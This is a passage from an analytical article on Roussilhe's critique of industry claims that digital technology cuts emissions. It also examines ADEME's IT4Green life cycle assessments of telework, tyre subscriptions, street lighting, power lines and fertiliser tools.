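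For ride hailing, meaning taxis booked by phone, the interviewers did ask how people would otherwise have travelled. Most of the trips would have been by public transport, and once the Carbon Trust counted the taxis' own emissions, the saving became an increase in emissions of 30.7 million tonnes. The Carbon Trust also counted the extra heating and electricity used by people working from home, which in China outweighed the savings from avoided commuting. It explicitly included rebound effects only for these two uses.

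Roussilhe calculates that at least 888 of GSMA's 2,140 million tonnes are extrapolated from the survey. The full amount is higher, since the twelve uses that the survey covered add up to about 1,050 million tonnes, or half of the total. He adds that the respondents make up only 0.00014% of the population they represent. This is a poor argument, because a thousand interviews can describe a large country if the people are chosen well. A larger sample would make the survey's results more precise but no more reliable, because of what respondents had to estimate. To value video calls, for instance, the survey asked people how much more often they would visit distant friends and relatives if smartphones did not exist. The Carbon Trust then assumed that each such trip by plane covers 1,800 kilometres. Video calls came to 149 million tonnes and conference calls, by a similar method, to 204 million.

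### Warehouses, gas meters and cattle

The other half of GSMA's total comes mostly from connected machines, for which the Carbon Trust relied on published studies. Inventory management, at 240 million tonnes, is larger than home sharing, which Roussilhe calls the largest item in the report. The reasoning is that a company that tracks its stock better needs less of it, and so needs less heated and lit warehouse space. The Carbon Trust took a 24% reduction in stock from GeSI's 2012 report and lowered it to 15% to isolate the effect of mobile technology, so the GSMA and GeSI estimates are not fully independent. A warehouse with 15% less stock also doesn't use 15% less energy unless its owner gives up the unused space.

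The Carbon Trust's estimate for gas in commercial buildings is not conservative, although it describes its choices that way. It had four studies of how much gas a business saves with smart meters: 42% in a General Electric case study, 29% at one company, 4.5% in a government source, and 7% in a controlled trial with 538 small and medium-sized firms. It chose 21%, close to the plain average, and argued that bigger firms would save more than those in the trial. This let a few favourable case studies outweigh the trial, which was the best evidence. Using the trial's result would reduce the estimated saving from 16.4 to 5.5 million tonnes, though this would hardly affect the total.

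GeSI made bolder assumptions about farming, where it expected digital technology to avoid 2 billion tonnes of emissions in 2030. Roussilhe lists three of them: 65% cuts in farms' energy use, fertiliser use and emissions from livestock digestion. His slides do not show whether GeSI applied these cuts to all farms or only to those that adopt the technology. Either way, the livestock cut is the hardest to believe, because cattle produce methane when they digest grass, and a sensor can reduce it only indirectly, for example by helping a farmer change the feed or keep fewer animals.

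GSMA found almost no savings in farming. In his 2021 talk, Roussilhe compared the two reports sector by sector and concluded that they sometimes contradict each other.

| Share of all claimed savings | GeSI, for 2030 | GSMA, for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport, work, health and daily life | 30% | 69% |
| Manufacturing | 22% | 11% |
| Farming | 17% | 3% |
| Buildings | 17% | 10% |
| Energy | 15% | 7% |

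The estimates cover different years and technologies, so their tonnages need not match, and the shares could change as new uses spread. Still, a government trying to find out where digital technology helps most would get two very different answers.

### Looking for the savings in recorded emissions

In April 2021 Roussilhe published an 80-page technical report comparing GSMA's claims with recorded emissions for the world, Europe and fourteen countries. He presented the results for transport in his talk. The savings GSMA claims for transport equal 8% of the sector's worldwide emissions in 2018, yet those emissions had grown by 21% between 2005 and 2017. In the European Union, GSMA claims a saving of 128 million tonnes for 2018 alone, while recorded transport emissions had fallen by only 33 million tonnes since 2005.

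These figures do not refute GSMA's claim, because emissions records do not include avoided emissions. If the European saving is real, then without mobile technology, European transport would have emitted 10% more in 2018 than in 2005, instead of 3% less. That is possible, and Roussilhe writes that the gap points either to an overestimate or to uncontrolled growth in the sector. The comparison does show that any savings were too small to reverse the growth in transport emissions worldwide.

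He also finds no apparent correlation between how digitalised a country is and the change in its transport emissions, but his own table shows one. For the ten countries that have a digitalisation score, the correlation is about −0.6, meaning that emissions tended to grow less, or fall, in the more digitalised ones. This doesn't prove that digital technology was the cause, because the countries with low scores, such as China and Brazil, were also poorer, and people there were still buying their first cars.

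Digital technology can also increase emissions elsewhere, which the industry reports barely cover. Roussilhe cites an oil and gas company that, according to the consultancy McKinsey, raised its offshore output by 2% by analysing equipment data in real time. If every offshore producer did the same, they would extract 193 million more barrels a year, adding 7.8 million tonnes of emissions at 40.7 kilograms per barrel. The per-barrel figure comes from a study of refining and excludes burning the oil, which releases roughly ten times as much. On the other hand, some of the extra oil would replace oil from elsewhere. Roussilhe also extrapolates from a single company to the whole world, which is what he objects to in GSMA's report. The example is mainly useful for showing that the same efficiency gain can cut emissions in a warehouse but raise them on an oil platform.

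### What the industry has changed

GSMA has since moved away from the ratio. Its 2021 follow-up covered four energy-intensive industries and, according to TechAfrica News (2021), assumed that the world halves its emissions by 2030. GSMA's *Mobile Net Zero 2025* (2025) still cites both reports as evidence that connected technology helps cut emissions, but gives no ratio. It refers readers to L.1480, an International Telecommunication Union standard for assessing a digital solution's net effect, including rebound effects.

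GSMA's research arm, GSMA Intelligence, adopted this standard in February 2026. According to its summary, *Enablement effect 2.0* (2026) looks "beyond headline efficiency gains" at the net impact in five sectors. The association has therefore accepted in principle one of the main objections to the 2019 report, that it neglected rebound effects. But adopting the standard does not supply missing data, such as where home-sharing guests would otherwise have slept. The new study also measures each region against a path to net zero in 2050 and calculates the reductions that region needs by 2030. Such a path is useful for planning but does not describe what would have happened without the technology.

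GeSI's position is less clear. The consultancy BCG attributes to GeSI an estimate of at least 2 billion tonnes saved a year through 2030. That minimum is compatible with 12 billion, but it is a far more modest claim.

Some large companies also have doubts. The head of TotalEnergies, who chaired the French business association Entreprises pour l'Environnement, wrote in the foreword to its *Le numérique allié ou ennemi de la transition écologique* (2022) that it was hard to tell whether the massive use of digital technology helps the ecological transition overall, because the methods of measurement were approximate.

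### How much anyone can know

Roussilhe reviewed the research on this question with two French computer scientists, Anne-Laure Ligozat and Sophie Quinton, in a June 2023 article for *Current Opinion in Environmental Sustainability*. The article, whose title begins "A long road ahead", covers the state of knowledge about the environmental effects of digitalisation. Roussilhe's home page also lists an independent study, *Towards a Fossil-Free Internet: The Fog of Enactment*, on research priorities in digital sustainability.

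In his 2025 slides, Roussilhe cites two sources for a similar conclusion. The UN climate panel wrote in 2022 that understanding of how digitalisation affects energy use and emissions is limited. Jan Bieser and colleagues concluded in 2023 that existing studies are not a reliable basis for estimating how much digital technology has actually cut emissions, partly because of rebound effects across the economy.

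The footprint of digital technology is less certain than *Quelle contribution du numérique à la décarbonation ?* suggests. In that paper, written for France Stratégie, a policy institute attached to the French prime minister, Faure and Roussilhe (2024) described the footprint as fairly well established and the savings as little known. But they expected French digital emissions to reach only 25 million tonnes in 2030, less than Roussilhe's later figure for 2022.

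Gritsenko, Aaen and Flyvbjerg (2024), in *Rethinking Digitalization and Climate*, go further and call the net effect unknowable. They point out that estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred depending on the method, and that digital projects often fail to deliver on time, on budget or as promised. They would prefer that governments and companies switch to renewable energy and manage their projects better, rather than refine the forecasts.

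Roussilhe considers the global effect of digitalisation uncertain, though he sees no sign that it has significantly changed the trend in emissions. He thinks the consequences are easier to assess for a single organisation, because the analyst can study the context in which people use the technology. This seems right, and the assessment is also more useful at that level, since nobody has to make a decision that depends on home sharing's worldwide effect on emissions. A company can compare its fuel bills before and after it installs route-planning software, and it needs the result to decide whether to keep paying for the software.

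### From "dematerialisation" to "twin transitions"

In a 2025 book chapter, "A Tale of Twin Transitions", Roussilhe looks to the history of ideas for an explanation of why the claim is popular when the evidence for it is so thin. His slides summarise that history as a shift in vocabulary, from "dematerialisation" (from about 1960) to "information society" or "information economy" (from about 1990) and then "twin transitions" (from about 2020). The European Union uses "twin transitions" for the idea that its green and digital goals support each other.

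Besides companies, the environmental organisation WWF and the World Economic Forum were both promoting digital technology as a climate solution almost twenty years before one of Roussilhe's talks, according to the talk's announcement. In April 2026, in *Ce que le numérique fait à la transition écologique*, Shulz (2026) asked, much like Roussilhe, how companies, scientists, activists and governments came to place environmental hopes in a technology that itself damages the environment.

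The industry reports suggest one reason people believed the claim. GeSI promises that the world can avoid the trade-off between prosperity and environmental protection. GSMA writes that mobile technology can cut emissions "without the imposition of government bans". A politician who accepts these promises does not have to ask anyone to drive, fly or buy less. This makes the idea attractive whether or not it is true. Its history can therefore explain why people believed it before they had good evidence, but cannot show that they were wrong.

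### The same promise for AI

In his June 2025 slides, Roussilhe follows the ten-to-one claim with a page headed "Le tour de l'IA/IA gen" ("The turn of AI/generative AI"). His example is a December 2022 publication by the OECD. His map of the digital sector separates AI data centres from "traditional" ones.

AI affects the parts of the digital sector very differently. Kamiya (2026), in *Mobile Net Zero 2026*, expects the electricity use of the world's data centres to double to about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, mainly because of AI and the largest cloud companies. Kamiya, who had corrected The Shift Project's figures on streaming and now works for GSMA, finds no material effect of AI on mobile networks so far. Direct traffic from generative AI nearly doubled in a year but is still only about 0.2% of the total. The emissions from making an average smartphone rose by 8% between 2023 and 2025,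 after years of decline, which he thinks is likely due to larger storage and AI hardware.

As potential benefits, GSMA mentions AI that helps discover battery materials and match electricity demand with wind and solar supply. Both could matter a great deal, since electricity systems cause nearly a third of the world's emissions, but GSMA doesn't estimate how many tonnes of emissions either would avoid.

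A case in GSMA's 2019 report gives an idea of what good evidence would look like, though it concerns sensors and data analysis and does not mention AI. Lineage, a frozen-food storage company, installed sensors and smart meters to map the temperatures in its warehouses and cool them when electricity is cheap. At 78 sites, yearly energy costs fell by 8% and the cost of electricity per item of food fell by 34%, which implies that the sites handled about 39% more food. The company also reports using 33 million kilowatt-hours less. These results come from a satisfied customer and have no comparison group, but they are based on bills and meters and show a fall in total consumption despite growth.

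Roussilhe would also ask whether such a system serves a sector that matters for the climate, whether it has worked on a large scale, and whether the benefit lasts. He applies a stricter test to new data centres. He told McGovern that France must cut its final energy consumption by 40% by 2050, and that any analysis of the sector should start from that target. Under such a limit, an AI data centre has to save energy elsewhere in the country, or other users must cut their consumption further.

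## Studies for ADEME on what digital services change

Besides taking the industry's estimates apart, Roussilhe has helped public bodies produce their own.

### From independent consultant to Hubblo

Bordage, de Montenay and colleagues (2021) thank Roussilhe in *Au-delà des chiffres* as one of seven experts who contributed to their case studies on the environmental impacts of digital technology.

On his home page as of May 2024, Roussilhe offers independent advice to public and private clients. He assesses the digital footprint of whole territories, analyses digitalisation as a risk in an unstable world, and draws diagrams of digital infrastructure. ADEME is the only client he names. He also lists his teaching at Sciences Po, in the School of Public Affairs and in a master's programme on how European cities govern the ecological transition.

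That July, France Stratégie (2024) published the paper he had written with Faure. It estimates how much carpooling platforms, telework and smart home heating could save in France each year, with rebound effects included. The telework estimate assumes that 10 million people work from home one day a week. The results range from 4.1 million tonnes saved to 0.1 million tonnes added, depending on the use and on how optimistic the assumptions are.

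Roussilhe was working at Hubblo by June 2025, and he seems to have collaborated with the firm before joining it. His home page describes Hubblo as a partner on a project for ADEME, and the project's 2024 report gives an affiliation for every author except him. Hubblo had already worked for ADEME on a 2023 study of digital uses in the Grand Est region, which France Stratégie (2024) lists in its bibliography.

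### A study for two ministries

ADEME launched the IT4Green project to find out whether digital solutions help the environment once all their effects are counted. The ministries responsible for ecology and digital affairs had requested the project (ADEME, 2025). Its partners were Hubblo, Mavana and DDemain.

In the first phase, the partners looked at what digitalisation might contribute to the environmental goals of six sectors, and analysed 30 solutions qualitatively to understand how each was supposed to help. They did not calculate net effects. ADEME put the French report online in November 2024. A 24-page English version, *Environmental assessment of the direct and indirect effects of digital technology*, followed in March 2025.

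Ekchajzer (2025), in *Effets nets*, gives the full citation of the 67-page French report. It lists nine authors, including Roussilhe and Hubblo co-founder David Ekchajzer. The list is alphabetical, so the order doesn't show who did what.

In the second phase, the partners calculated net effects for fewer solutions. ADEME released five cases in November 2025, in a set of documents totalling 771 pages according to ADEME's monthly catalogue (2025). The English synthesis, ADEME's *Direct and indirect environmental quantification of digital impacts in use cases* (2026), covers nine cases. ADEME's catalogue credits the synthesis only to the four organisations, so Roussilhe's personal authorship is documented for the first phase but not for the calculations.

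### How the assessment works

The method is a consequential life cycle assessment covering about ten environmental criteria. The analysts first choose which solution to assess, and this choice can bias the result. Ekchajzer warns of cherry-picking, where a company assesses a flattering product that may bring in little of its revenue. The analysts also decide whose point of view to take and in what setting the solution will operate.

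Next comes the reference scenario. Ekchajzer takes a household that replaces an oil boiler with a connected heat pump, and lists five possible comparisons:

- the old boiler
- the average heating system on the market
- the minimum that regulations require at the time of replacement
- the equipment that a control group of similar households ends up with
- a low-tech alternative, such as a lower temperature or a smaller heated area

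Suppose, with invented figures, that the boiler emits 6 tonnes a year, the average system 2 and the heat pump 1. The heat pump saves 5 tonnes compared with the boiler but only 1 compared with the average system. If the boiler was about to break down anyway, 1 tonne is the better estimate of the saving.

The analysts then draw a tree of consequences, with a branch for each thing the solution might change. Roussilhe teaches this step with an e-reader, which he compares with printed books. One branch is the footprint of the device. Another is the paper books it replaces, and the analyst must find out whether it replaces all, some, or none of them because the owner keeps buying both. People may read more, for instance in the evening or while travelling. Copy protection may prevent them from passing a book on, so a friend who wants it has to buy another copy. In the longer run, people may need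 less space to store books. In a position paper on digital technology, ADEME (2025) notes that the overall balance for cultural services such as e-readers is not always positive.

For each branch, the analysts estimate how much an activity changes and multiply that change by the impact of one unit, such as a printed book or a kilometre of driving. They add up the results separately for each environmental criterion. They also test whether a rebound effect could cancel the gain, and consider whether each effect would occur everywhere or only under certain conditions.

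### The tyre subscription

One case is tyre subscriptions for haulage companies. Instead of buying tyres, hauliers pay a tyre company to manage them using digital tools, and well-managed tyres save fuel. ADEME estimates that one tyre company's roll-out would avoid 1.6 million tonnes of CO2 over 13 years, or about 123,000 tonnes a year.

Hauliers who spend less on fuel may drive more. ADEME calculates that if they drove 1% further, the saving of 1.6 million tonnes would become an increase of 177,000 tonnes. The extra driving would therefore emit the sum of the two, about 1.78 million tonnes. If emissions are proportional to distance, all the driving in the calculation emits a hundred times as much, about 178 million tonnes, and the original saving is 0.9% of that.

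| Increase in driving | Emissions from extra driving | Net effect over 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.60 Mt saved |
| 0.25% | 0.44 Mt | 1.16 Mt saved |
| 0.5% | 0.89 Mt | 0.71 Mt saved |
| 0.9% | 1.60 Mt | About zero |
| 1% | 1.78 Mt | 0.18 Mt added |

ADEME published the first and last rows, and the others follow from them.

The agency calls this the most striking example of a rebound effect in the study. It shows how small the saving is, but it isn't evidence that hauliers would drive 1% more. Fuel is typically about a quarter of a haulier's costs, so using about 1% less fuel lowers total costs by about 0.25%. For driving to increase by 1%, demand would have to grow four times as much as costs fall, an unusually strong response. An increase of around 0.25% is more plausible, and it would leave more than two thirds of the saving intact. Hauliers could still spend the money they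 save on something else that pollutes.

ADEME thinks the subscription itself might limit the rebound, because the company sells a service instead of a product. That would depend on the contract, since a subscription gives a haulier a reason not to drive further if it charges by the kilometre, but not if it charges a flat monthly fee.

### Small gains in all five cases

All five solutions released in 2025 benefit the environment in ADEME's assessment, though the agency calls the benefits limited and fragile.

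| Solution | Estimated benefit | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Telework | 2–4% of the emission cuts needed from private cars | More energy use at home, more metals |
| Tyre subscription | 1.6 Mt of CO2 avoided over 13 years | Sensitive to extra driving |
| Optimised street lighting | Positive before rebound effects | The simplest system does better than the connected one |
| Optimised high-voltage lines | 43,912 tonnes of CO2 avoided over 16 years | More metals |
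| Optimised nitrogen fertiliser | Useful, above all on uneven soils | May lock farms into current practices |

Telework is the oldest of these ideas. Ekchajzer traces it to 1973, when Jack Nilles suggested that working remotely could spare growing cities from building more transport infrastructure. ADEME finds that the benefit comes mainly from avoided commuting and will shrink as cars become electric. In *Télétravail*, a newsletter article on the study, Bresson puts the saving from widespread telework at 4 to 8 kilograms of CO2 equivalent per inhabitant per year, which is less than 0.1% of the average French person's emissions of about 9 tonnes.

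The figure is so low partly because many jobs can't be done at home. Fewer than one in five workers teleworked at least once a week in 2023, and most of them were managers. Teleworkers also still make some of the trips they used to combine with their commute, such as taking children to school. Bresson adds that in the long term, people may move further from work and into bigger homes with room for an office, though this effect is hard to measure.

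The high-voltage case concerns dynamic line rating, which lets a grid operator send more current through a line when the weather keeps it cool. This makes better use of renewable electricity. ADEME says the saving represents 0.36% of the emission cuts that the electricity sector must make by 2030. If that percentage counts all 16 years of savings, the share achieved by 2030 is smaller. The figure of 43,912 tonnes is also more precise than any comparison with a hypothetical future can justify.

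The most useful result for a town council is that the simplest digital street lighting system, which has no network connection, is better for the environment than the connected one. The connected system also makes it easier to add energy-intensive "smart city" services later, and the town may spend the money it saves on something that pollutes. Either effect could outweigh the connected system's climate benefit.

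The farming case has the least certain outcome. ADEME accepts that the fertiliser tool is useful but says digital technology alone won't get a farm to its climate targets. A farmer who has invested in it may also be less inclined to consider bigger changes, such as organic farming.

### How this fits with Roussilhe's scepticism

ADEME described the results as "plutôt positifs" ("rather positive"), which sounds more favourable than anything Roussilhe has said about the subject. But savings this small are compatible with what he had argued five months earlier, that digitalisation does not noticeably change the trend in emissions. He had never claimed that no digital solution could work.

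ADEME says it gave priority to solutions that had already shown promise of a measurable benefit in practice, so five positive results out of five are weak evidence about digital technology in general. If anything, they strengthen the sceptical case, since even these favourable candidates made only a small difference. In its position paper, ADEME had similarly concluded that digital efficiency gains in heavy industry are small compared with those from changing the production process or the energy source.

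The study also supports Roussilhe's complaint in a 2021 talk that the industry counts only greenhouse gases when it talks about positive impacts. Telework and dynamic line rating both reduce emissions, but they need more electronic equipment and so increase the depletion of metals and minerals, which a carbon calculation does not measure.

In his slides from June 2025, Roussilhe distinguishes solutions that operate in a controlled environment from those that depend heavily on how their users behave, which helps explain why some of the gains look safer than others. A grid operator decides how much current to send through a line, whereas the benefit of telework depends on where millions of people choose to live and how they heat their homes. By that test, the power-line saving is more dependable than the telework saving, though much smaller.

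ADEME left generative AI out of the five cases because the technology was too new to provide the data that a life cycle assessment needs, and because very few of its uses aimed directly at reducing environmental impacts. The study therefore neither supports nor refutes claims about AI's climate benefits.

### Objections to the method

The choice of reference scenario can make almost anything look good. Ekchajzer cites a study that found AI systems emit 130 to 1,500 times less CO2 equivalent per page of text than human writers. The comparison treats the writer's emissions as avoided, but a writer who loses a commission still eats, travels and heats a home. He doesn't think analysts should therefore give up on reference scenarios. An analyst can also choose a low-tech scenario to bring simpler options into the discussion, much as the street-lighting study did.

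It is also difficult to weigh one kind of damage against another. Ekchajzer points out that a gain in one criterion does not simply cancel a loss in another, and that they may occur in different places. A town in France may benefit from lower emissions while a mining region elsewhere is damaged by metal extraction. ADEME reports the increase in metal depletion separately, which at least lets readers see the trade-off. Someone still has to decide how much extra mining is acceptable to avoid a tonne of CO2, because a life cycle assessment cannot settle that question.

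The data are often poor as well. Ekchajzer quotes a contributor to an earlier ADEME estimate of an email's footprint, who calls the work "du très bon bricolage" ("very good DIY"). To estimate the impact of a home internet box, this person weighed their own and then looked for a similar electronic component in a commercial database. Corlay, Pelcat and colleagues (2026), in *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?*, explain that such improvisation is common because manufacturers keep their processes secret and measuring every flow of material in a factory would be impractical. Analysts therefore rely on chains of models that are hard to validate. Corlay and colleagues propose an open collection of models in which anyone could trace where a number came from.

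Their criticism mainly concerns the direct effects of equipment, but they add that indirect effects remain difficult to quantify "in a robust and comparable way". They cite ADEME's work with consequence trees as an attempt to do so. Indirect effects are harder to quantify than direct ones because the analyst must also predict behaviour. ADEME admits that it fully quantified very few rebound effects, for lack of data, and concludes that the real benefits are probably even smaller than the published ones. This is a reasonable inference for telework and tyres, though some omitted effects could be favourable. Bresson mentions fewer road accidents and cleaner air as possible benefits of telework.

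ADEME accepts the objection that results depend on context, and says that anyone considering a digital solution should assess it case by case. This is honest, but it reduces the study's practical value. A town that wants to modernise its street lights can learn from the published case which effects to look for, but it needs its own figures to know whether it will save anything.

Ekchajzer goes further than most critics and calls environmental assessments tales (*contes*), a play on the French word for accounts (*comptes*), because their authors' values and interests help shape the rules of calculation. He says the tool doesn't suit his vision of the ecological transition, but he defends using it because institutions are adopting it and it gives critics a legitimate way to show how small the gains are beside other measures. The argument is persuasive as strategy, but if analysts hope a study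 will support a critical message, it becomes more important that readers can check the assumptions behind that message.

### Metals and data centres

Roussilhe's home page also lists him as a member of the steering committee for an ADEME study of the digital sector's demand for metals, which was under way in May 2024. The subject is close to his research on the materials used in chips, and to the increase in metal use that IT4Green later found. Steering committees normally advise on a study's scope and comment on drafts, so his membership does not make him an author.

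ADEME's outlook for data centres does not list him among its four named authors either, although Hubblo belonged to the consortium that produced it. *Prospective d'évolution des consommations des centres de données en France* (De Montenay, Petit and colleagues, 2026) models five futures up to 2060. One continues current trends, and the other four follow ADEME's existing scenarios for the ecological transition, which range from frugal living to a bet on technologies that repair environmental damage. It distinguishes data centres in France from those abroad that serve French users.

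They estimate electricity use, greenhouse gas emissions and land use, but leave out the resources and electricity needed to manufacture servers. If an operator replaced servers early with more efficient ones, the results would show lower electricity use but not the additional chip production.
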